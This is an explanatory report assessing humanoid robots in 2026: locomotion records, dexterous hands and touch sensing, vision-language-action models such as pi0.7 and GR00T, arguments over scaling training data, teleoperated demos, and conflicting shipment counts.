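Humanoids probably fall furthest short of people when moving through clutter and crowds. Zhang and colleagues connected their walking policy to an autonomous navigation system, so a humanoid can choose a route as well as follow one. Fern said a scientifically interesting test would be to put a robot in "a brand-new location", such as a crowded market, and have it squeeze through tight spaces without hitting anyone. No robot in the Beijing half-marathon attempted anything like that.

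### From a sprint record to general mobility

Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of iRobot, argues that observers wrongly treat one good performance by a machine as a sign of general competence, as they would with a person. It would be safe to assume that someone who ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds could also stop, climb stairs and get up off the floor, because people learn those things years before they learn to sprint. The way robots are trained suggests that Brooks is right. A robot learns what its reward and simulated world contain, so a policy trained to sprint on a flat track may never have been trained on stairs.

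The records rule out weak or slow legs as an explanation for humanoids' poor mobility. Ding thinks hardware is no longer the limit and that developers can now concentrate on the algorithms. But the sprinters and the half-marathon winner are specialist machines, and the models that customers buy aren't necessarily as strong.

If Huang meant only that some robot would reach human level at some physical skill in 2026 (Reading A), he was right by April. Humanoids surpassed the best human runners this year, though a year earlier they were less than half as fast as Bolt.

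The evidence doesn't support reading B. Production humanoids can do many of the separate things it requires, at least in a laboratory, but the races show nothing close to an adult's reliability. Lightning fell at least once in 21 kilometres. An adult who walked five kilometres a day and fell at that rate would fall about every four days. The comparison is harsh because Lightning was running at seven metres per second, and one robot's race is a tiny sample. A fairer test would count falls while standard production robots and ordinary adults walked the same route through an unfamiliar building, with stairs, wet patches and something to carry.

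## Hands, touch and fine manipulation

Most manual jobs require fingers, unlike the year's running and jumping records. In the session where he made his forecast, Huang said that hands and their motors were hard to build and that robots needed a sense of touch. Robot makers released much better hands in 2026, but the software that controls the fingers still often fails, even at ordinary tasks such as plugging in a charger.

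### Why a hand is hard to build

By a common count, the fingers and thumb of one human hand have 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for the joints to move. A robot hand with that many has to fit roughly as many motors, plus gears, wiring and sensors, into very little space. Boston Dynamics says the real challenge is matching a human hand's dexterity, touch and slimness in something that can also lift heavy objects and survive hitting a table.

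Small motors turn fast but weakly, so builders add gears. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the motor's torque, or turning force, by about 100 and divides its speed by 100. But friction in the gears absorbs light pushes on the finger before they reach the motor, so the motor can't be used to sense them. *NEO's Hands* (2026), 1X's description of the new hand for its household humanoid NEO, calls ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 common. 1X uses about 5:1 to 15:1, low enough that the motors can be used to measure how hard something pushes on a finger.

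Low gearing makes motors run hotter. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. For the same output torque, a motor geared at 10:1 has to produce ten times as much torque as it would at 100:1, and so a hundred times as much heat. Low gearing therefore requires bigger motors, which don't fit in fingers. 1X puts them in the forearm, where people have most of their gripping muscles, and runs tendons through the wrist to pull the fingers.

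Tendons wear out. iFixit lists an earlier specification for 1X's tendon drive, with a life of 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. If a robot completed 480 work cycles a shift and gripped ten times in each, its tendons would last about 417 shifts at normal load and 21 at triple load.

Boston Dynamics chose the opposite layout for Atlas's new hand. The motors sit in the finger joints, as modules that a technician can replace, according to *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (Фокин, 2026). The hand is slightly larger than an average person's and has four fingers, including the thumb. After taping their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day, the engineers decided that a fifth finger wasn't worth three more motors.

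Robot hands built for research also use compressed air, fluid-filled pouches and materials that contract under light. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) compares these methods on force, speed and ease of control, and finds that their strengths complement one another.

Many robots avoid the problem by using a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. But *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* lists tool use and handling long or thin objects among the tasks that need a hand with more joints than a gripper has.

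*How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an October IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". The article adds that hands built to human size end up fragile, expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations. Even so, *Getting a grip* (People's Daily, 2026) cites an estimate that China sold about 19,200 dexterous hands in 2025, more than triple the 2024 figure, though sales figures don't show how buyers used the hands.

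### Two new robot hands and a human one

| | Human hand | 1X NEO hand (July 2026) | Boston Dynamics Atlas hand (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | About 21 in the fingers and thumb, plus the wrist | 22 in the fingers and palm, 3 in the wrist | 13 |
| Force | Roughly 50–80 newtons in a fingertip pinch | Up to 45 newtons per finger | — |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, 1,000 of them at each fingertip | Pressure, location and slip, on fingertips and other surfaces | Sensors on fingertips and palm |
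| Price | — | $20,000 for the whole robot | — |
| Service life | Decades, with self-repair | Wrist tested past 2 million cycles under load | Replaceable motors |

The NEO figures come from its maker, except the price, which is from eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. The receptor counts are from Brooks. Фокин gives no force, price or tested lifespan for the Atlas hand.

On paper, NEO's hand is close to a human one in joints and not far behind in strength. 1X claims that it matches or exceeds "human performance in fine manipulation", citing tasks such as picking coins out of a wallet, zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C charger. If NEO could do all this reliably by itself, it would go a long way towards meeting reading D, which covers the ordinary range of physical tasks. But 1X publishes short films without the number of attempts, the success rate or the time taken, and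 does not say whether a person was teleoperating the robot. The films are therefore weak evidence of the robot's skill, though they are good evidence about the hand. 1X itself acknowledges a remaining barrier, saying that the new hardware leaves data as "the only barrier to capabilities".

Atlas's new hand has nearly twice as many degrees of freedom as its predecessor, which had seven. It can turn an object in its grip, or hold a drill while pressing the trigger. 김 (2026) reports in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* that the hand drilled through wood and tightened a nut with its fingertips. According to Фокин, Boston Dynamics had run only its first experiments in moving control software from simulation to the real hand.

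### What touch adds when picking up a screw

A robot that has to pick up a 3-gram screw from a table and start it in a hole can use a camera to find the screw and guide its hand towards it. But the fingers block the camera's view as they close, just when an error of a millimetre starts to matter.

Once the hand makes contact, the robot starts to rely on touch. A rise in pressure at both fingertips means the fingers have something between them, while pressure at the very tip of one finger probably means that finger has hit the table. Without this information, a robot can close its fingers on nothing or keep pushing down on the table.

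Next the robot has to choose how hard to squeeze. Two fingertips can hold the screw if 2μF is at least the screw's weight, where F is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. The screw weighs about 0.03 newtons, so with μ = 0.5 each finger needs only 0.03 newtons. That is about the lightest force the fingertip sensors on the humanoid Figure 03 can register, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*. If the screw is oily and μ is 0.1, each finger needs five times as much force, and a camera can't measure friction in advance.

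The usual solution is to grip lightly and watch for slip. Just before an object slides, it drags the skin sideways and sets off tiny vibrations, which nerve endings in human fingertips detect. A robot can sense the same sideways force, called shear, and tighten its grip before the object falls.

The screw may also be lying at the wrong angle, so the fingers have to roll it until it points downwards. At the hole, the robot has to tell from small changes in force whether the threads have caught or the tip is scraping along the edge, because its fingers may block the camera's view.

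Brooks describes a test of how much people rely on touch, from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long, although she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. Fingertip touch wasn't strictly necessary for the task, but few employers would accept a worker who had slowed down that much.

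### Touch sensors and training data

One common type of touch sensor is a small camera behind a soft gel pad. When the pad presses on an object, the camera records how the gel deforms, and markers in the gel show shear. GelSight Mini and DIGIT work this way. These sensors capture fine detail, but they can be bulky and detect contact only on the pad.

Another type of touch sensor is a thin grid of sensing points. *Symmetry-Aware Fusion of Vision and Tactile Sensing via Bilateral Force Priors for Robotic Manipulation*, from February 2026, used 32-by-32 grids with three readings at each point. It reports a 100% success rate at screwing a nut onto a bolt by touch alone, though probably in simulation. Robots can also estimate contact from force sensors in the wrist or from the motors, as NEO does. Such estimates cover the whole hand but locate contact less precisely.

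Recording touch for training takes more effort than filming. For *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person performed each task about 100 times with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera and, for most tasks, GelSight touch sensors. The person could see only the camera's view, so that the robot would later have similar information. The match was imperfect because the person could feel a knock anywhere on the gripper, while the sensors covered only the inner fingertips.

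Individual sensors differ too. *TACTIC* (2026) also uses about 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with four pairs of DIGIT pads so that the software doesn't rely too much on the quirks of one pair. Brooks describes another method, in which MIT researchers attach a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

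### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks's essay is about humanoids trained mainly on video, and he names Figure and Tesla as companies using that approach. Figure planned to train on video shot from a person's point of view, and Tesla's workers wore cameras as they folded shirts and picked things up.

The companies hope to repeat what happened with speech, images and language, where systems learned from huge amounts of data with few hand-written rules. Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data carefully in all three cases. Speech software receives sound already divided into short frames and frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks have a built-in structure modelled on the visual system of animals, and language models receive text in ready-made pieces. There has been no comparable technology for recording, storing and playing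 back touch. Video doesn't capture touch, so Brooks thinks more video won't help.

He also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy only reacts to the latest sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan, such as "get the match out, turn it round, strike it", and use touch to adjust the plan as they go.

Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He has a commercial interest, which he discloses. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he isn't building humanoids. That interest is a reason to check his evidence, but the argument about data doesn't depend on it.

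### The case for video and teleoperation

Brooks quotes Figure's answer that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, "making it possible to transfer knowledge directly from everyday human video". *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* adds that a human-like body is easier to teleoperate, and that the internet already has plenty of video of people.

A developer could accept that touch matters and still defend this approach. Video could teach the general steps of a task, such as which part to pick up first and where to hold it, and a much smaller set of recordings from real robots could then teach grip. Some tasks also barely need touch. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels by opening and closing its hands with a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, and can check its grip by sight.

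Teleoperation is a better argument against Brooks. The expert operators in the RoboDojo tests never failed, so robots under skilled control can evidently do a lot of fine work without anything like human skin. But the operators had spent their whole lives handling objects, and a policy trained on video lacks that experience.

### Testing both sides against 2026 results

ContactBench is the clearest test because Xiang and colleagues compared camera-only policies with versions that add touch. They used a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, not a humanoid, and trained each policy separately for each task. Every policy had 30 attempts per task, each limited to one minute.

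| Task | Person's time | Best camera-only policy | Best policy with touch | Time of the best policy, relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 7.6 s | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0.87× |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 19.7 s | 17 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1.50× |
| Take one utensil from a bin | 11.8 s | 16 of 30 | Not tested | 2.05× |
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 17.5 s | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 1.22× |
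| Pick up a thin card | 7.5 s | 14 of 30 | Not tested | 1.11× |
| Plug in a charger | 7.3 s | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.89× |

The times make the robot look better than it is, because they exclude failed attempts and because the person was using the hand-held gripper with only its camera view, which is presumably much slower than using bare hands.

The camera-only policies failed in ways Brooks would expect. They kept pushing a charger whose pins had missed the holes, stopped pushing before it was fully in, and picked up several chopsticks instead of one. Even the best policy pressed with more than 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4-kilogram object, in 40% of its attempts to plug in the charger.

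Yet adding touch didn't fix these problems, and made some worse. When people couldn't see the pins, they felt around for the holes, but the policies never learned to do this from the recordings. With the Allen key, the touch policies often treated a slip in the grip as a sign that the screw was tight, and stopped too early. Some collisions happened on the back of the gripper's fingers, where there were no sensors.

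Touch did help in one test. When a door looked the same but its knob had to turn 80 degrees instead of 60, one policy that used touch still opened it in 53% of attempts. The other three policies, including one that also used touch, almost always failed, so how a policy uses touch seems to matter more than whether it has touch sensors.

These results support Brooks's claim that developers don't yet know how to turn touch into something a robot can learn from, but they give less support to his pessimism about training at scale. π0.5, which was pretrained on a large and varied dataset before it was trained for each task, beat a simpler camera-only policy at four of the six tasks and tied with it on the doorknob task. ContactBench is only an indirect test of Figure's plan because the task recordings came from a hand-held gripper, not from film of people's hands.

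### The best fine-handling results of 2026

Other policies that use touch did better, on different robots and tasks. One described in *RATE* (2026) inserted a USB plug in 15 of 20 attempts, screwed on a bottle cap in 17 of 20 and inserted a power plug in 12 of 20. *RATE* also checks how hard the robot pressed, using a limit on how far the touch sensor deforms. The robot stayed within that limit in 14, 17 and 10 of its successes, respectively.

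Many policies plan a short burst of movements at once, so they can't respond to a slip until the burst is over. *RT²C* (2026) feeds in new touch readings while the robot is moving. The system succeeded in 95% of attempts at gripping a blueberry, 100% with a dropper and 90% with a light bulb, but only 30% with a bottle cap. Its average success rate across all ten tasks was 76.5%, the same as that of a rival, MoDE-VLA. π0, a general-purpose policy normally run on camera images without touch, averaged 71.5%. In *TacPAC* (2026), a related approach, the robot predicts what it will feel next and corrects its movements in real time.

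Every score in *RT²C* is a multiple of five, which is consistent with 20 attempts per task. Confirming a 99% success rate would take about 300 attempts.

The best evidence on speed comes from the August robot games in Beijing, where a pair of robot hands won a contest by fastening 18 screws in under five minutes, according to People's Daily. That averages less than 17 seconds per screw, including the time to pick up the screwdriver, and might be fast enough for some assembly work. However, a winning run doesn't show how often the hands fail, and the task was known in advance.

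Reading D would require this kind of success across many household and workplace tasks, including ones the robot had not practised. In early December the published results still came mostly from policies trained for particular tasks, and many of those policies failed at least one time in four. Reading C requires less of the hands, because an employer can choose a job with large, rigid parts that a robot can grip with little sense of touch.

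## Doing unfamiliar tasks without human help

A robot with good legs and hands still needs software to decide what to do when the room, the object or the job is new. Most leading developers use vision-language-action models for this. The best of these models improved a great deal in 2026, and they often succeed more than nine times in ten on tasks they have practised. They do clearly worse on tasks they haven't practised. The best-measured results of the year came from robot arms, not humanoids.

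### How a vision-language-action model works

The American company Physical Intelligence released the model π0.7 on 16 April 2026 and published an unusually full description of it in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 4 billion belong to Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned to connect pictures with words. Another 860 million make up the "action expert", which produces the robot's movements.

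If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, a planning model breaks the task into short steps, such as "open the fridge door". These words leave out details such as how to grip the handle, so an image generator can draw what the robot's cameras should see once the step has gone well. π0.7 receives the step and the drawings, along with live images from up to four cameras, a few seconds of earlier images and the robot's current joint positions.

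The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a plan of 50 small movements. The random start helps when people have recorded the same task in different ways. If half of them reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged the two would drive the arm into the cup, but this method can produce a path round one side.

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots make 50 of these movements a second, so a plan covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a new plan based on fresh images, so it corrects its course two or three times a second.

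### What the models learn from

Teleoperation provides the most direct training data. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the model until it produces similar movements in similar situations. Each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time.

Film of people working is cheaper because recording it doesn't require a robot. Nvidia proposed a version called EgoScale this year, in which people wear cameras while they work. In *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, a column on the Chinese site ifeng, 刘 (2026) reports that the approach quickly became one of the industry's main options, although converting the film into movements for a particular robot body is still expensive. Developers also generate data in simulation, but the quality of that data depends on how accurate the simulated physics is.

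π0.7 learned from teleoperated recordings, film of people and material from the web. It also learned from earlier models' attempts, including failures. Failures would normally teach a model bad habits, so people scored the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and π0.7 saw those labels during training. When the robot is working, the developers ask for a score of 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

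### Why practice doesn't always carry over

A model can match its training recordings while ignoring the instruction. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of people clearing tables, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. A model that had learned only this habit would look competent until it was given a different instruction. Ai and colleagues therefore tested the models by asking for dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. The company's earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. In a similar test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite task, and it succeeded only with the generated pictures.

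Small errors also build up. If the robot grips a plate slightly crookedly, the plate ends up in a position that wasn't in the human demonstrations. The model then has less relevant training data to guide its next movement, so it is more likely to make another error. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that these models are quite hard to make reliable, even though getting them to succeed some of the time is fairly easy. In a five-minute task with a new plan every half second, the model makes 600 plans. If one plan in a thousand contained a mistake the robot couldn't recover from, it would finish the task only 55% of the time. The company's remedy is to let the robot practise while people correct it, and to use reinforcement learning to favour the attempts that go well.

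Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* identifies another weakness in these models. They cope well with new words and objects but less well with physical behaviour they haven't seen, because their vision-language part learned to produce text about pictures and never had to predict how a towel folds or what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it. Nvidia proposes a "world action model", built on software that predicts how a scene will change. It supplies such software, called Cosmos 3, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But it is also conceding a weakness in robots that its chief executive expected to reach human level this year.

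A task can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a robot may handle one well and another badly. *MESA* (2026), a framework for testing robots, covers semantic, spatial and compositional generalization. Roughly, these mean handling new words and objects, new positions, and new combinations of skills the robot already has. Compositional generalization matters most for Huang's forecast, because people rely on it whenever they start a new job.

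### π0.7 and the air fryer

In the most discussed test of the year, Physical Intelligence asked a mobile robot with two arms to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had not collected any demonstrations of a robot cooking with one. According to its paper *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish.

A person then talked the robot through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and with this coaching it succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The researchers repeated the coaching several times and trained the planning model on the instructions. After that, the robot did roughly as well without a coach as it had with one. Nobody had to teleoperate it through the new task at any point.

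It isn't clear how new the task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, plus related material in DROID, a public dataset made with a different robot arm. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* mentions only two relevant recordings. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review's October article *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon* reported that this small amount of data may explain the result.

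That seems too dismissive, because closing a basket is only one part of loading a potato, and the robot had to combine it with skills from elsewhere. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are new to their model, but argue that compositional generalization means recombining familiar skills.

The robot's uncoached attempt matters more to Huang's forecast than where its skill came from. An adult who had never used an air fryer would manage with the single instruction the robot received, so the robot clearly fell short of reading D, the ordinary range of physical tasks. Needing coaching is less of a problem under reading C, a defined job for a full shift, because employers expect to train new staff. A robot that can learn a job from a few spoken lessons would be much easier to put to work than one that needs hundreds of recordings.

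### Success rates on new tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. A robot with a 70% success rate would complete five unfamiliar chores without a failure about one time in six, compared with about six times in ten at 90%.

On practised tasks such as making espresso, this one general model matched specialist versions that the company had tuned for each task, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did. The researchers also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up spills, and it followed far more of them than the company's earlier models had.

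One experiment compared π0.7 with ten expert teleoperators at folding shirts using a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms. The researchers had plenty of recordings of small, light arms folding shirts, but none of the UR5e doing so. The operators averaged 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e either. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%. The operators did slightly better on partial progress, scoring 90.9% against 85.6%.

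Moving a skill to a very different robot is a real achievement. π0.7 used a vertical grip that suited the larger arms instead of copying the recorded movements, in which people had tilted the small gripper to pin the cloth to the table. But the experiment doesn't show that the model folds shirts as well as a person does. The operators were using clumsy equipment for the first time, and people folding by hand would be unlikely to fail with one shirt in five.

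The π0.7 tests used single arms, fixed pairs of arms and mobile two-armed machines, all with simple two-fingered grippers. Ai and colleagues describe no tests on a humanoid. A humanoid with legs has to keep its balance while it reaches, and one with jointed hands has many more motors to control. π0.7's developers also ran the tests themselves. RoboDojo's testers got a far lower success rate from π0.5, an earlier model from the same company. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason to want outside tests of π0.7.

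### The models built for humanoids

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced on 30 July that Google DeepMind was teaching robots whole-body control "from feet to fingertips", fine dexterity and teamwork. A picture in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Colinmaire, 2026) shows the company's model running on a humanoid called Apollo 2.

Developers have often used separate software for walking and for handling objects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body with a single model, so it can walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up. This matters because unfamiliar tasks can require moving the whole body at once, as when a person bends, steps and stretches to reach under a table. But Constantin adds that the robot's dexterity still lags.

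DeepMind followed this with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model and says it improves dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments. The comparison is with DeepMind's own earlier models, so it doesn't establish how close the new one comes to human ability. The emphasis on dexterity and reliability fits the weakness that Constantin described in July.

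Nvidia's GR00T is also for humanoids. The company introduced the first version, N1, in March 2025 and had reached N1.7 by September 2026. Like π0.7, GR00T N1 has a slower part that interprets the instruction and a faster part that generates movement. 刘 reports that N1.7 can divide a long task into subtasks, which makes the robot less likely to lose its place, and can control individual fingers. Nvidia recommends it for moving materials, packaging and inspection. At the Computex trade show, the company also presented a reference design for developers to build on, which pairs GR00T with a humanoid body from Unitree.

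N1.7 is the first version of GR00T that Nvidia has licensed for commercial use. The licence only gives companies permission to use the model in products, though 刘 takes it as a sign that N1.7 can support the move from the laboratory to the market. To judge whether the model is ready, a buyer would need to know how often a GR00T-controlled humanoid completes a packaging task it hasn't practised.

### Whether more data will be enough

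Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued at Davos in January that no humanoid maker knows how to make its robots intelligent enough for useful work. He objects that the methods behind language models don't work for robots. Jonathan Hurst's own company, Agility Robotics, makes humanoids, but he thinks the belief that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. *Media Monitor* reports both men's views.

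He also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. On its own, this comparison might mean that robots need a different way of learning, or simply that they need more data.

Those who favour more data argue that critics said similar things about language models before larger ones proved them wrong, and some measurements support their case. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports scaling laws for robots, meaning that performance improves predictably as training grows. It also reports that models below a certain size stop benefiting from more data, which it calls ossification. Earlier work had seen this in language models with around 10 million parameters,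 but in robotics it affected models with around a billion. If that is right, some earlier results may have been disappointing because the models were too small, not because the approach was flawed.

Generalist's results since then are consistent with this. According to The Robot Report, GEN-0 improved on every unpractised task the company tracked, but wasn't good enough for commercial use. Its successor, GEN-1, had more data, more computing power and better algorithms. Robotics & Automation News reports that GEN-1 has a 99% success rate on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, and works up to three times faster. Each of these results required only about an hour of robot data, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*.

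The 99% figure is for tasks the robot has practised, so it isn't evidence that GEN-1 can do unfamiliar ones. If an hour's practice is enough, factory robots may not need to do unfamiliar tasks very well, because a factory could easily spend an hour on each new job. A household robot would meet new tasks too often for that, and its owner probably wouldn't want to record them.

Physical Intelligence has evidence of its own. Sergey Levine, one of its founders, told BusinessGhana's source that once a model starts to remix what it has learned, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". Ai and colleagues tested two parts of this idea:

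- They trained eight versions of π0.7 on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of them, with and without the labels for speed and quality. With the labels, the model kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse. Without them, more data could make it worse.
- They removed the most varied 20% of the robot data from one version and a random 20% from another. The version without the varied data did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount left.

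Both experiments support collecting more data but show that quantity alone isn't enough. A robot that has to use an air fryer would probably gain little from another thousand hours of data on folding the same shirts.

A scaling law can also be real but too slow to help. Such laws often take the form error = A × D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes four times as much data if α is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1. The error is also often the model's error in predicting movements, which doesn't correspond neatly to how many tasks the robot finishes.

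The industry is about to test the argument on a large scale. 刘 reports that the leading datasets had only just reached a million recordings at the end of 2024, and that the online retailer JD.com now plans to collect 10 million hours. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day lives through about 17,500 waking hours by the age of four, so JD's target is about 570 times as long. If robots trained on that much varied data still can't handle a new kitchen, too few hours will be a poor explanation for the failure. LeCun would have a strong case that the learning method is at fault, and Brooks could point out that a child also feels what it touches.

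The dispute matters less than it seems for a forecast about 2026, because even the broad range of tasks on which Generalist claims GEN-1 is commercially viable falls far short of the ordinary range of human work. In August, seven months after Huang's forecast, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing gave weak generalization as one of the two main reasons factories have not widely adopted robots. He said this despite his commercial interest in factories buying more robots.

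### Hidden help at the World Robot Conference

Wang was speaking at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, where robots were sorting goods, folding clothes and making coffee instead of dancing or turning somersaults as in earlier years. But 刘 found that few worked reliably. Engineers stood by to adjust them, more complicated tasks often went wrong, and the housework demonstrations were basically unusable. These criticisms are more convincing because the column is otherwise very favourable to Nvidia and optimistic about the industry.

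Many of the applications on show still relied on remote control. As at CES, visitors who don't know this will credit the robot with the operator's judgement. They will overestimate its ability to generalize most of all, because an operator can easily adapt when someone moves the cup or hands over an unfamiliar shirt, and this is the test the robot's own software is most likely to fail.

Some companies also brought equipment to collect training data in the hall for a tailor-made performance. This is harder to detect, because the robot may be working by itself when the public arrives. But it has practised with that table, under those lights, and probably with the same objects. Given how badly policies did in RoboDojo's changed scenes, practice at the venue could greatly improve its performance.

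Collecting data on site isn't necessarily deceptive. A company installing a robot in a factory might do the same, and the customer would be happy if the robot then worked all year. It misleads when the audience takes the performance as evidence that the robot could do the same tasks in their own homes. A visitor could learn a lot by asking to swap one of the objects for something from their own bag.

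The audience also can't tell how much of the task the engineers are doing without a count of their interventions. Restarting a robot twice a day is ordinary maintenance, but an engineer who straightens the shirt before every fold is doing part of the task.

Video makes all of this easier to hide. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) says demo videos are a poor way to judge progress, but outsiders have little else because robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that they can try themselves. That is a problem for Nvidia's claim that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics has arrived, because millions of people could test ChatGPT with their own questions.

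According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review reported in October that 1X's NEO, which is sold for home use, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. A task completed with an operator's help is not evidence that NEO can do it alone, though buyers may find the service useful and the recordings could help train later models.

### The duck robots in Berlin

On 21 October Huang appeared on stage at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin with several Microducks, two-legged robots 25 centimetres tall. The French company Pollen Robotics developed them with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026) reports that he asked them to do somersaults and later ordered them to take a nap. Three promptly fell over, but the fourth needed more prompting. Another faced the wrong way as he finished his speech, and he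 told it to "pay attention, stay focused".

Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, concluded that the demonstration exposed limits in motion control, understanding of instructions and stability. That may be true of the ducks, but their failure is very weak evidence about humanoids. A small robot shaped like a duck doesn't have a humanoid's body, motors or hands, and may not run the same kind of model. The failure could also have had a trivial cause, such as a microphone that didn't pick up Huang's voice in a noisy hall. If all the ducks had lain down on command, that would have been equally weak evidence that humanoids were close to human level.

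## How many humanoids were shipped and who bought them

Humanoid makers shipped more than 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 16,000 in all of 2025, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported the newer figure. Most buyers wanted a robot for research, entertainment or recording training data, and a robot can be worth buying for those uses without matching a person at a job. Sales can still be a better sign of usefulness than a stage show, because buyers have decided the robot is worth paying for.

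### From the factory to regular use

A humanoid can be counted when its maker finishes building it (production), when the maker delivers it to a buyer (shipment), when someone sets it up at the buyer's site (installation), or if it then goes into regular use on a task the customer wants done (deployment). Each count should be smaller than the one before.

*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports figures from Unitree's listing prospectus. The company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, about 9% fewer than it built. Some buyers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year.

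The bigger drop seems to come after installation. The founder of LinkerBot, a Chinese maker of robot hands, estimated that customers had installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only low thousands were working. If that means 2,000 or 3,000, at least 85% were not working. This is one executive's estimate, but Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gave a similar account in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). She said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies using them to generate training data.

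A figure for humanoid "installations" may be a count of shipments. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes the 2025 total as installations. In August 2026 the firm projected more than 50,000 shipments for the year and called that growth of 210%, which implies that 2025 shipments were also about 16,000. Counterpoint therefore seems to use the two words for the same thing, and some of the robots it counted as installed may not have been set up.

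### Why the counts for early 2026 disagree

At least five organizations counted the humanoids shipped between January and June 2026, and the highest count is more than double the lowest.

| Organization | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 272% | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% | — |
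| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | 95% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | — | Almost all |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China alone | — | 97% |

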